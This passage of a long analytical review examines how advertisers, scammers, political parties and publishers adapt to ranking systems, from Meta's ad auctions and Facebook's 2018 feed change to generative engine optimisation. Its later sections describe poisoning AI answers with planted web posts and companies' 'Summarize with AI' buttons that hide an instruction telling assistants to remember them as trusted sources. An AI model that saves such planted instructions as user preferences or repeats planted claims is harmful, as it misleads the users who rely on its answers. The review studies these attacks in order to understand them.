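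Burtch and colleagues, most of whom worked for Meta, had much more data. They compared the audiences in 181,890 A/B tests on 86 characteristics, including 72 numbers that Meta's ad-ranking models use to describe each user. In 22% of comparisons, the audiences differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation. They also examined 3,204 "Lift" tests, which compare people eligible to see an ad with a random group from whom Meta withholds it. In those tests, only 0.16% of comparisons showed differences this large.

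They argue that divergent delivery is intentional and useful because it shows advertisers how each campaign would perform in normal use. This is a fair point if the shop wants to choose an ad to run on Meta next week. The results are less helpful for choosing a message for a poster, and Detroit wanted to use its results for posters and job fairs. Even on Meta, the result depends on how the current model selects audiences, and a later model may select them differently.

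Even with lift tests, comparing two ads also compares their audiences, because each test measures an ad's effect on the people the algorithm chose for it.

Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance when both ads had identical settings for goals, targeting, budgets, bids and placement. This evidence is encouraging but limited because such tests are rare. The researchers had three in their main sample, 17 more from a two-year search, and one they ran themselves, and they don't claim that these settings always work. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a study of social media comments, used another safeguard. Its budget was large enough to reach nearly everyone in the chosen audience, which leaves the algorithm little room to choose who sees each ad.

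### Fake clicks and deceptive advertisers

Some people create false labels on purpose. In click fraud, a rival might click on an ad to waste the advertiser's budget, or a website owner might click on ads that earn the site money. Suppose ad A gets 20 real clicks in every 1,000 showings, and a rival adds 20 fake ones. The model learns a click rate of 4%, which raises A's score with the plain headline to 0.080. A now beats B and pays 1.25 per click, including the fake ones. That comes to 2.50 per real click, more than A's bid of 2.00, so A would do better to lose these auctions.

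Deceptive advertisers get real clicks from people they mislead, and each of these clicks becomes a positive example for a model trained on clicks. Bottou and colleagues warned about ads that drew many clicks and led to spam sites.

The best recent evidence comes from internal Meta documents that Horwitz (2025) reported on for Reuters. In them, Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, and estimated that it showed users 15 billion scam ads a day. *Meta is still profiting from scam ads despite promises to crack down* (Jacobs) adds that the 15 billion figure covers "higher risk" ads with signs of fraud, which brought in about $7 billion a year. These are Meta's own estimates, not counts of proven scams. Meta calls the 10% figure rough and overly inclusive, according to IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew*.

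According to the same documents, Meta bans advertisers only when its ad system estimates at least a 95% probability of fraud. It charges other suspected scammers more to compete, which it calls "penalty bidding". Suppose a scam ad bids 2.00 with a click rate of 6%, and the penalty halves its score from 0.120 to 0.060. The ad still beats B, but its price per click doubles from 0.83 to 1.67. A penalty this size raises the platform's income from the scam without removing it. Cutting the score to a third would make the ad lose. The effect of the real system depends on the size of its penalties.

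According to Jacobs, users who engage with scam ads also tend to see more of them, as one would expect from a model that treats their clicks as signs of interest. The reporting describes the system and its results, but not how scammers changed their ads in response or what later models learned from those ads.

Meta says it fights scams aggressively because users and legitimate advertisers don't want them. It reports removing more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained, but this doesn't show how many remained. Social Media Today's *Meta sued by Consumer Federation of America* notes that Meta also told Reuters that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 2025. There may have been fewer scams, or people may have stopped bothering to report them. Internal documents from 2023 indicated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected about 96% of valid reports.

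Two lawsuits allege more than the documents show. The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta in April 2026, alleging that it misled users about their safety and put advertising revenue ahead of preventing fraud. The complaint also alleges that Meta removed some fraudulent ads from its public ad library after Japanese regulators began searching it for scams. Lennett (2026) points out in *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms* that much of the case relies on the Reuters reporting, so the suit doesn't independently confirm that reporting. Meta said that the allegations "misrepresent the reality of our work" and that it would fight them (TradingPedia, 2026, *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Scam Ad Profits*). Rhode Island sued in October 2026, alleging that Meta profited from scam ads and helped create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging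 it profits from scam ads*).

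## Political parties and politicians

Parties and politicians buy advertisements, but they also post for free and compete for places in the feed, as creators do. They want votes, which likes and shares indicate only roughly. Their accounts are public and often go back many years, so they are easier to study than most creators. Facebook's internal documents also record what parties said about one change in its ranking.

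### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product managers would aim to help people interact with friends and family instead of helping them find relevant content. He cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected users to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reported that the change was also motivated by a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017 and by staff fears that users might eventually leave.

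The new formula favoured posts that produced "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Facebook measured its success with a points system:

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

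Suppose a party's post about a new bus route draws 200 likes and 4 long comments. Before multipliers, it scores 200 + 120 = 320 points. If the party's attack on a rival draws 60 likes, 40 angry reactions and 20 long comments, it scores 60 + 200 + 600 = 860 points, more than twice as many from fewer responses.

Tests in August 2018 suggested that the change had worked as a business measure. People spent less time on Facebook, as the company had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in Facebook's repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined.

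### What publishers and parties told Facebook

BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook by email that autumn. He cited a BuzzFeed list of 21 remarks supposedly typical of white people, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Meanwhile, the company's news videos and posts about animals struggled. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. His email doesn't measure how much the company changed what it made.

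Facebook's data scientists warned in a memo of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and company researchers concluded that publishers and parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism.

A Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative, according to an internal report of April 2019 by two Facebook researchers. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

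This is the most direct evidence that politicians had the ranking itself in mind, but it rests on what unnamed parties said about themselves. The 80% figure is one team's estimate. Hagey and Horwitz report no count of the party's posts, and outsiders can't count them without knowing which party it was. A party also has a reason to blame the algorithm if it wants Facebook to change the ranking or is embarrassed by its own attacks.

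The risk protection firm Constella Intelligence reported that insults and threats on Spanish political Facebook pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. The ranking change happened during those months, but the separatist conflict alone might have caused the rise.

### Proposed fixes and Facebook's defence

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", meaning posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Colleagues later focused on downstream MSI, a part of the ranking formula that raised a post in someone's feed if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A party's post attacking an opponent could rank higher in a supporter's feed because the supporter's friends were likely to argue about it.

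In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other content. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but wouldn't launch the change if it came with "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". He was judging a correction to the metric partly by its effect on that metric. In 2021 Facebook expanded tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

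Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, said that people will find some way to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to find and limit the damage. Facebook denied that a ranking change was "the source of the world's divisions" in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. It pointed to research showing that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades, and that meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for well-being than the alternative. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that Facebook caused polarisation as a whole, but long-standing divisions are not evidence against the parties' narrower claim that the change affected what they posted.

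### Did the change help some parties more than others?

Republicans complained about the change too. Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's digital strategist in 2016, thought Facebook's talk of a healthier platform was a pretext for reducing the spread of conservative videos. The figures for local parties later moved in the other direction.

Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, compared posts by local Republican and Democratic parties on Facebook and Twitter from January 2016 to August 2021. According to UPI's *Research shows local GOP content was amplified after Facebook algorithm change*, Facebook users shared the Republican posts 1,684,586 times in the first half of 2019 and the Democratic posts 800,659 times, although the Democrats posted more often. A year earlier, the Democrats had received nearly 50% more shares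 than the Republicans. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022) reports that Twitter had no similar rise.

The Twitter comparison makes a general surge in Republican enthusiasm a less likely explanation, though the two platforms have different users. The timing doesn't fit well with the theory that the ranking change caused the Republican rise. Facebook announced the change in January 2018, but the Democrats were still ahead that spring, and the Republican rise began only in the autumn, when the country was also holding midterm elections. Reuning said he couldn't establish the cause without access to the algorithm.

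Shares measure how widely posts spread. These figures don't show whether parties adapted to ranking algorithms, because a local party's shares can double without any change in what it writes.

### How negative parties' posts were

*Patterns of Negative Campaigning during the 2019 European Election*, by Baranowski, Kruschinski and colleagues, covers 8,153 Facebook posts by parties in 12 countries, including Poland and Spain, from the month before the vote. Trained coders read the posts and classified a post as negative if it criticised a political opponent and as balanced if it contained both criticism and praise.

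| Type of post | Share of all posts |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 49% |
| Positive | 26% |
| Negative | 17% |
| Balanced | 8% |

Only about a quarter of the posts criticised an opponent. One party in one country could still have reached 80% negative posts, particularly if its staff defined "negative" more broadly, but that figure is no guide to parties in general.

Users shared negative posts more often than positive or neutral ones. According to the paper's abstract, they also shared negative posts more than balanced ones, but that difference was not statistically significant. For parties in national government, balanced posts did best. Opposition parties made attacks in nearly 20% of their posts, compared with 10% for governing parties, though they probably would have attacked more on leaflets too.

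Baranowski and colleagues conclude that users and algorithms do more than parties to make Facebook campaigns negative. Their data support part of this, since most posts weren't negative and the negative ones were shared more. But they had no record of how many people Facebook showed each post to, so they can't tell how much of the extra sharing came from users and how much from the ranking. They also studied only one campaign, more than a year after the ranking change, so they couldn't see whether parties had become more negative.

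Among 14,293 Facebook posts that parties in 12 countries published shortly before the 2014 and 2019 European elections, the share appealing to fear or anger rose from 4.7% to 8%. Attacks on opponents rose from 5% to 7%. Conservative parties, which had rarely used such posts in 2014, contributed most to the shift. This is consistent with what parties told Facebook, but the increases are small, and much else changed in European politics and on Facebook in those five years. Posts that appealed to fear or anger already drew more shares in 2014, so this advantage predates the 2018 formula.

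The 7% and 17% figures both measure attacks on opponents in the 2019 campaign. Different coding rules, countries and dates can more than double the apparent amount of negativity. This is another reason to distrust a percentage from a party that never explained how it counted.

### Learning from likes

Researchers can test whether politicians adapt by following individual accounts and checking whether a well-received post leads to more posts like it. Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) did this in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, using about 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress from 2009 to 2019. They used software that scores text from 0 to 100 by how likely a reader is to find it rude or disrespectful.

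The average rudeness score of politicians' tweets rose 23%, from 11.8 to 14.5. Among ordinary American users it rose 28%, from 21.1 to 27.0, so politicians didn't become ruder faster than everyone else. Politicians' scores still rose after the researchers controlled for the civilian average. Part of the increase came from ruder people joining Congress or tweeting more, since the yearly rise fell from 0.33 points to 0.23 when the researchers controlled for differences between politicians.

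Frimer and colleagues then tested whether rewards came before changes in tone, using this equation for each account:

next incivility = a × recent incivility + b × recent reward for incivility + error

Incivility is a politician's average incivility score over 50 tweets. The reward is how steeply likes or retweets rose with a tweet's incivility score across the latest 50. Suppose a senator's rude and polite tweets usually do equally well, but in one run of 50 the rude ones get far more likes. If b, the coefficient on the reward, is positive, her next 50 tweets will tend to be ruder than her recent tone alone would predict. The estimate of b was positive for both likes and retweets.

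This is good evidence of the order of events, but something else could cause both the likes and the insults. A bitter dispute that lasts for weeks may lead followers to reward insults and also give the senator more reason to write them. Frimer and colleagues found no rise in incivility in congressional floor debates between 1995 and 2020, which counts against the idea that politicians became ruder everywhere. That finding doesn't show that likes are the cause, because people may also be more polite in person.

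Schöll, Gallego and Le Mens, in *How Politicians Learn from Citizens' Feedback*, examined what politicians talk about instead of their tone. They collected 1.5 million tweets by 1,265 members of Spain's national and regional parliaments from 2016 to 2019 and trained a language model to identify those about gender issues. In their theory, a politician keeps a running estimate, V, of how popular an issue is. After each tweet on the issue, the estimate becomes

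new V = (1 − γ) × old V + γ × feedback.

Feedback is how far a tweet's retweet count is above or below the politician's usual level, in standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. The best-fitting learning rate, γ, was about 0.07. At that rate, a tweet that does two standard deviations better than usual raises V, the estimate for its issue, from 0 to only 0.14, and it takes about ten tweets on an issue to replace half of the old estimate. In this model, politicians respond more to repeated success than to one viral tweet.

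When V for gender issues rose by one unit relative to other issues, politicians' attention to gender rose the following month by about 7.7% in relative terms. This meant about one percentage point more of women's tweets and a quarter of a point more of men's. In a placebo test, the researchers swapped each politician's estimates with those of another politician of the same sex in the same month. The effect disappeared, so politicians weren't just following a topic that had become popular with everyone.

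Women in the sample devoted 11.2% of their tweets to gender issues and men 3.4%. Tweeting about these issues also increased women's retweets more than men's, and Schöll and colleagues conclude that this difference contributes to the gap. A rough calculation suggests that the contribution is small, though they describe their estimates as conservative. On the log-odds scale of their model, the difference in feedback adds about 0.02 to a gap of about 1.3, or less than 2%.

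Feedback doesn't always reward hostility. In *From Attention to Dialogue*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied more than 3,000 American state legislators on Twitter in 2020 and 2021, including about 82,000 posts that addressed or retweeted someone from the other party, and compared each post's engagement with the legislator's own recent median. After weeks in which cross-party posts did unusually well, Republicans mentioned opponents about 2.2% more and Democrats about 1.3% more. Incivility raised engagement by 18% when Republicans replied to opponents, but lowered it for both parties when they mentioned opponents in their own posts. These are small associations from two unusual years, but they suggest that the feedback that teaches some politicians to insult opponents can also teach politicians to talk to them.

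### The audience or the algorithm

None of these researchers could see how the platform ranked each post. This matters because the number of likes depends on two things:

likes = people shown the post × share of them who like it.

Suppose a platform shows a politician's attack post to 10,000 people and 3% like it, then shows a plain post to 5,000 people and 4% like it. The attack gets 300 likes and the plain post gets 200, so the politician may conclude that followers prefer attacks, even though a smaller share of the people who saw the attack liked it.

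Frimer and colleagues found signs that uncivil tweets get more likes because more people see them, rather than because people approve of them. Uncivil tweets got more likes in total but fewer per retweet, and in separate tests people thought worse of the tweets that had more likes. The extra exposure needn't come from an algorithm, however, because retweets spread a post to more people whether or not a platform ranks by engagement. In 2009, when Twitter still showed its timeline in chronological order, the most uncivil tweets already got about twice as many retweets as the most civil. By 2019 they got nearly 15 times as many. Twitter had introduced ranking by then, but American politics had also become more hostile, and we can't tell from the ratio how much each contributed.

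If politicians mainly respond to the ranking algorithm, a platform could reduce attacks by changing its weights. If they mainly respond to their audience, new weights would limit how many people see the attacks, but parties would keep writing them. A party might also attack for reasons unrelated to likes.

*Insult Politics in the Age of Social Media* (Motte, 2025, preliminary draft) offers evidence of such a reason. Motte compared tweets by the same member of Congress in the same week and found that toxic ones got about 17% more likes. (The ratios from Frimer and colleagues are much larger because they compare the two ends of the scale.) Politicians who were already very toxic got no extra likes. Motte also matched bursts of toxic tweets to survey interviews in each representative's district. Stated support for the representative rose by 2.4 percentage points in the following week, then returned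 to its earlier level. A politician who cared only about votes might therefore send the same tweets. But the rise was concentrated among people who got their political news only from social media, so ranking may have influenced which voters saw the tweets.

Another approach is to compare a ranked feed with an unranked channel. Kistner, Heseltine and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Partisanship and Representation in Online Congressional Communications*, collected about 5 million tweets, 2.5 million Facebook posts and 184,000 email newsletters by members of Congress from 2009 to 2022. They found that negative and partisan messages were much better received on social media than by offline audiences, a misleading signal they call the "social media feedback mirage". The comparison shows that likes are a poor guide to what constituents want. It can't isolate the algorithm's effect, because people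 who follow politicians on Twitter are a different audience from those who read newsletters from their own representative.

Schöll and colleagues came closer by following individual users. A given user was 9% less likely to retweet a politician's tweet about gender issues if a man had written it, even after the researchers controlled for the user's general interest in the subject and in that politician. The difference seems to reflect users' taste, but Twitter's ranking could also produce it if it favoured women's tweets on the subject. The study used a random tenth of the tweets by the politicians each user followed, and Twitter may never have shown some of those tweets to that user.

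A platform could separate the two explanations by showing a random selection of politicians' posts to more followers, much as Bing randomised its reserve price for ads. It would have to choose those followers at random, because a ranking algorithm picks people who are likely to respond. Some posts would then collect more likes by luck. If politicians went on to write more posts like those, they would be responding to exposure, which the ranking controls. If they responded only to the share of viewers who liked a post, they would be following their audience. The test would treat the audience's taste as fixed, although years of ranked feeds may have helped to form it.

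### Romania's annulled election

Campaigns can also organise the responses to their posts. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate with little support in the polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election after campaigning largely on TikTok. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days after the president declassified intelligence reports about the campaign.

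Those reports described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and paid influencers who talked about the qualities of an ideal president without naming anyone, while other accounts promoted Georgescu in the comments. The services believed a state was involved and pointed to Russia, which denied involvement. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of TikTok that month, covering its recommender system among other things.

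If the reports are right, the network did on a large scale what Instagram engagement groups do for influencers. It supplied false labels, as comments and views, to a system that treats them as signs of interest. The declassified documents are intelligence assessments that include little of the underlying evidence. They don't show how far the videos would have spread without the network, how many votes it changed, or what TikTok's model learned from the activity.

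### Which links researchers observed

The evidence on politicians is strongest for how they respond to ranking algorithms, which is one link in the feedback loop. Most outside researchers had public counts of likes or shares, which are a small part of what a platform logs.

| Source | Deployed ranking | Change in posts | Logged responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagey and Horwitz | Internal documents | Parties' own accounts | Partly, from internal documents |
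| Reuning and colleagues | Date of the change only | Not measured | Public counts |
| Baranowski and colleagues | Not observed | One campaign only | Public counts |
| Frimer and colleagues | Not observed | Observed over ten years | Public counts |
| Schöll and colleagues | Not observed | Observed month by month | Public counts |
| Biswas and Lin | Not observed | Observed week by week | Public counts |
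| Kistner and colleagues | Not observed | Observed over 14 years | Public counts |
| Motte | Not observed | Studied rewards, not learning | Public counts |

Nobody in this group observed retraining. Facebook's staff could have looked for its effects after 2018 by giving an old and a new version of the prediction model the same political posts. If the new version predicted more comments on attacks, they could have retrained it without the posts that parties wrote after the ranking change. A smaller difference between the versions would then have suggested that the parties' adaptation had changed what the model learned.

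## Publishers and marketers facing search engines and AI answers

Web publishers have been adapting to search engines since the 1990s, longer than anyone has adapted to a ranked feed. They call this work search engine optimisation (SEO), and it ranges from writing clearer page titles to deception. Many of the same people now try to influence the answers AI tools generate.

### Links, pranks and content mills

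Google's ranking treats a link to a page as a sign that the page is worth reading. A page ranks higher for a phrase if many other pages link to it using similar words. Once a high rank was worth money, publishers built link farms, groups of sites that exist mainly to link to one another. These arranged links distort search rankings much as arranged likes distort a feed.

Pranksters used the same weakness for "Google bombs". In the mid-2000s, a search for "miserable failure" returned George W. Bush's official biography first because bloggers had linked to it with those words. Google was reluctant to correct such results by hand, but by January 2007 it had changed its algorithm, and these searches typically returned articles about the prank instead. Some marketers bought suspicious links to a rival's site, hoping that Google would penalise the rival.

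Content mills published large numbers of cheaply made pages targeting the words people searched for. In February 2011 Google responded with Panda, an update that lowered the rank of sites Google judged low-quality and affected nearly 12% of search results. Sites with a lot of advertising fell, while news sites and social networks rose. Panda rated a whole site or section, so a few hundred weak pages could lower the rank of good ones, which gave publishers a reason to delete the weak pages. Google also published 23 questions to help publishers judge their own sites. Many publishers complained that sites copying their articles now outranked the originals.

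In these episodes, Google's engineers changed the rule after seeing how publishers had exploited it. The episodes are good evidence that publishers respond to a deployed rule, but not that a model made errors because it learned from the data they altered.

### Platforms that depend on another company's ranking

A forum or review site ranks its own users' posts, but search engines and AI answer systems also rank the site. Its traffic can collapse without any change to its pages. For example, a version of Google's Panda algorithm released in May 2014 lowered the rankings of price-comparison sites and content aggregators. In August 2026, a Search Engine Land headline, *Reddit's ChatGPT Search citations fell 86% in four days*, reported a much faster fall.

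London Loves Business' *AI answers are the new shop window* reports that the review site Trustpilot was ChatGPT's second most cited source, after Wikipedia. The count, by Sorank, a company that sells software for tracking AI answers, covered 301,025 answers from five AI models over 13 months. The average number of sources ChatGPT named per answer fell from 7.4 in February 2026 to 1.7 in June, then rose to 4.1 in August. A site whose share of citations stayed the same would have lost about three quarters of its citations by June and then regained some. Its managers might well have attributed these changes to something they had done.

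These platforms also attract people who want to influence the systems that cite them. The platforms' moderators then have to deal with posts written to rank well in another company's system, even though they don't set or see its rules.

### Generative engine optimisation

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of changing online content so that AI tools mention or cite it more often. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues introduced the term in *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2023). They rewrote web pages in several ways, gave them to a language model as sources, and measured how much of the answer drew on each page and how early its citation appeared. Adding quotations, statistics and references worked best, raising this measure by up to about 40%. Filling a page with search keywords, an old search engine optimisation tactic, had little effect.

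Adding statistics can raise a page's score on this measure whether they are true or invented, though only true ones improve the page. The measure also compares sources within an answer, so one page gains at another's expense, and the benefit would probably shrink if every publisher made the same changes. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* that tests of this kind start with pages that are already candidates for the answer, so they don't show whether the engine would have found those pages on the open web.

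Businesses have a growing reason to try to influence AI answers. Christopher Mims, in a Wall Street Journal column carried by Mint, cites an estimate that chatbot links bring websites more than 230 million visits a month, three times as many as a year earlier. Liu and colleagues found 13 companies advertising generative engine optimization (GEO) services, with entry prices in the English-language market ranging from $29 to $2,500 a month. They didn't verify the companies' claims of success.

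### Three routes into an answer

A publisher's claim can reach an AI answer through a page the assistant finds while answering, text in the model's training data, or a note in the assistant's memory of a particular user.

| Route | What the publisher influences | When answers can change |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Pages the tool can find | Once the tool's search index includes the page |
| Training | Text used to train a later model | When the company releases that model |
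| Memory | Notes in one user's account | In that user's later conversations |

Only the second route changes the model's training data directly. But a page written for retrieval stays on the web, where an AI company may later collect it for training. Researchers who find a planted claim in an answer therefore have to establish whether it came from retrieval or training before they can conclude anything about what the model has learned.

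### Pages found at the time of the question

When an AI tool searches the web, it typically rewrites the user's question as one or more search queries, collects pages, ranks them, and has a language model write an answer from the highest-ranked ones. Any new page that ranks high enough can affect the answer, even if the model doesn't change.

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain got AI tools to repeat a false claim by publishing a blog post. He told Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he wrote about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing an imaginary contest in South Dakota, on a personal website with little traffic. By the next day, AI tools were repeating his claim to be a champion, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. Germain's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*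 names ChatGPT and Google among them.

Schneier (2026) covered the test under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data*, but the delay of one day suggests live search rather than training. A reader commented below the post on 25 February that Grok already described the article as a deliberate fake. Grok presumably found coverage of the hoax, just as searches for Google bombs came to return articles about the bombs.

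In March 2026, Liu and colleagues asked ten AI search tools the same 120 questions and recorded 17,211 citations. The 20 most cited sites accounted for 20.5% of citations on DeepSeek and 70.8% on Baidu's Wenxin, with the other tools in between. Of each tool's ten most cited sites, six to ten accepted posts from ordinary users.

In April they posted articles on nine such sites. The articles covered an invented "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented keyboard, and whether AI would replace junior programmers within five years. Each article contained distinctive details, so the researchers could tell when an answer had used it. They then asked every tool about all three topics each day for a week.

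| Topic | Tools that cited the posts | Answers citing the posts | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Programmers' jobs | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages cover only tools that cited the posts, counted from the day each tool first cited them. Across all tools, topics and days, 176 of 1,004 answers cited the posts, and 129 of those were about the invented concept.

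Planted posts can work for more than one odd phrase. The team then tried ten more invented topics, including products, places and food, and answers on nine of them cited the posts or repeated a planted detail, though one answer out of 210 was enough for a topic to count. Across all answers in this follow-up, 32.4% cited the posts and 28.8% repeated a planted detail. The keyboard's poor result therefore doesn't show that invented products usually fail. The question about programmers may have had a weak result because it had to compete with an established discussion, but one topic isn't enough to confirm this.

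AI search tools can cite a page without repeating its claims. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* compares the four English-language tools. Perplexity cited the posts about the invented concept in 13 of 35 answers but repeated none of the planted details. Grok cited them in 30 of 32 and repeated a planted detail in 53%.

Where a post appears also seems to matter. Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of matched posts about five little-known places, and in each pair the tools first picked up the post on a site they often cited. Forty posts on a self-hosted site got no citations within a week, although Germain's single post on his own site worked within a day. The topics and questions differed, so neither result gives a general rate for personal websites. When the researchers deleted their original articles after 11 days, one tool, Doubao, kept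 citing the invented concept for the remaining four days of the test.

Real companies also use openly slanted pages. Search Engine Journal describes an account of dozens of "best ecommerce platform" lists that Shopify published with itself in first place, and that ChatGPT then cited when it recommended Shopify. The lists may have helped, but Shopify is well known, and ChatGPT might have recommended it anyway. Testing an invented brand rules out existing fame as the cause. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT recommended a researcher's fake deodorant over real products, though one success doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

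In a much larger study of ordinary answers, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 Google searches on trending topics in March and April 2026 (WashU, 2026). Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, appeared for 13.7% of the searches. Compared with the first page of ordinary results, the overviews relied less on content posted by users, and their sources had higher average credibility scores. This is evidence against the idea that planted posts dominate Google's AI answers, at least on topics that many outlets cover.

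The cited pages didn't support, or contradicted, about 11% of the checkable claims in the AI overviews, so an overview can be wrong even when it cites a credible source. Of the cited sites, 29.8% didn't appear on the first page of ordinary results. Publishers who have learned to rank well in Google therefore also have to learn the partly different way the overviews select sources.

### Text learned in training

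The evidence for influence through training is much weaker. Mohanadasan (2026), in *ChatGPT Already Knows Who It'll Recommend Before It Searches*, read 60 conversations and found that ChatGPT put brand names into its search queries before it had fetched a page. Those names may well have come from training. But a model would learn the names of popular brands even if nobody had tried to influence it, so the conversations don't show that ChatGPT used those names because of marketing written for AI tools.

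Liu and colleagues explicitly leave training out of their study. A researcher could test whether models pick up published text in training by publishing an invented phrase, waiting for a model trained on later data, and asking both that model and an earlier version about the phrase with web search switched off. The researcher would have to keep the experiment secret in the meantime. If a later model can describe the Cactus Gravity Protocol, the information may have come from news coverage of the experiment.

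The best-known claim of deliberate influence concerns Pravda, a network of websites that republishes pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The sites have few human readers, which led some researchers to suspect that they are aimed at AI models. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots repeated false claims the network had spread in about a third of tests. The tests covered 15 claims that NewsGuard had chosen, and some prompts assumed that a claim was true or asked for help spreading it.

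Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion later that year in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* In their test of four chatbots, about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and about 8% referred to Pravda sites. These references mostly appeared in answers about data voids, which are subjects that reputable outlets have barely covered. The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable because the questions differed, but data voids better explain the pattern of citations. This explanation also fits the results for the Cactus Gravity Protocol, which had no other coverage.

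Nick Koudas, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Mims for his Wall Street Journal column that an AI tool's answers are harder to influence on a subject it already has a lot of information about. The column also mentions a company that wanted ChatGPT to stop saying it was based in China. Its marketing agency couldn't get the answer changed because major news outlets had already reported where the company was based.

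A data void doesn't rule out manipulation. Liu and colleagues created one on purpose and then filled it, and a network that publishes enough articles will fill some voids by chance. Pravda can probably affect answers on obscure subjects, but there is little sign that it steers chatbots generally. A chatbot's citation of a live Pravda page is evidence of retrieval. A false claim without a citation could have come from retrieval or training, so NewsGuard's figure doesn't show that the network changed what any model learned.

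### Notes in an assistant's memory

Many assistants keep notes about a user's preferences and use them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to add recommendations to these notes. When a reader clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on one of these companies' websites, the assistant receives a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves the instruction, weeks later it may treat it as the user's own preference.

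Microsoft's security researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, including some in finance, health and law. All were real companies rather than criminal groups, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools that marketers promoted as a way to increase a company's presence in AI answers.

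These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft doesn't give a success rate or measure how many recommendations changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its sample would also miss buttons that nobody shared by email, so the true number of companies may be higher.

A false memory affects only the user whose account contains it, unlike a planted web page, which can affect everyone who asks. The memory could reach training data if the assistant's maker trained on that user's conversations, but Microsoft presents no evidence that this has happened.

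### When publishers move the answer

A ranked list leaves publishers' pages as they are, but an AI tool combines them into an answer and then cites the pages that support it. A publisher who rewrites a page to win a citation may therefore change the answer as well. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, study this as a game. As in the exposure games between creators, each text is a point in space, and a publisher can move it. The publisher's payoff is

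share of citations − λ × distance from the original text,

where λ sets how costly it is to depart from what the publisher wanted to write, and distance is the squared gap between two points. The answer is also a point:

answer = α × average of the k texts closest to the question + (1 − α) × the platform's own knowledge.

The weight α determines how much the answer depends on publishers. The platform then cites texts according to how close they are to this answer.

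Suppose texts lie on a line from 0 to 1, with the platform's own knowledge at 1 and two publishers starting at 0. If α is 0.5, λ is 1 and the answer uses both texts, the answer is at 0.5 and each publisher gets half the citations. If the platform cites only the closest text and one publisher moves to 0.1, the answer moves to 0.525 and that publisher gets every citation at a cost of 0.01. The rival can then take all the citations by moving to 0.2, which shifts the answer to 0.575.

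They keep overtaking each other until moving further costs nearly as much as the citations are worth. One then gives up and returns to 0, so the other can also move back towards 0 and save most of the cost. The race then starts again, as it did among the advertisers at Overture. No pair of positions is an equilibrium in this example, and Dekel and colleagues prove that such games exist whether the answer uses all the texts or only some.

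They also examine gentler rules. One is a linear rule that gives each of n publishers

1/n + m × (others' average distance from the answer − own distance).

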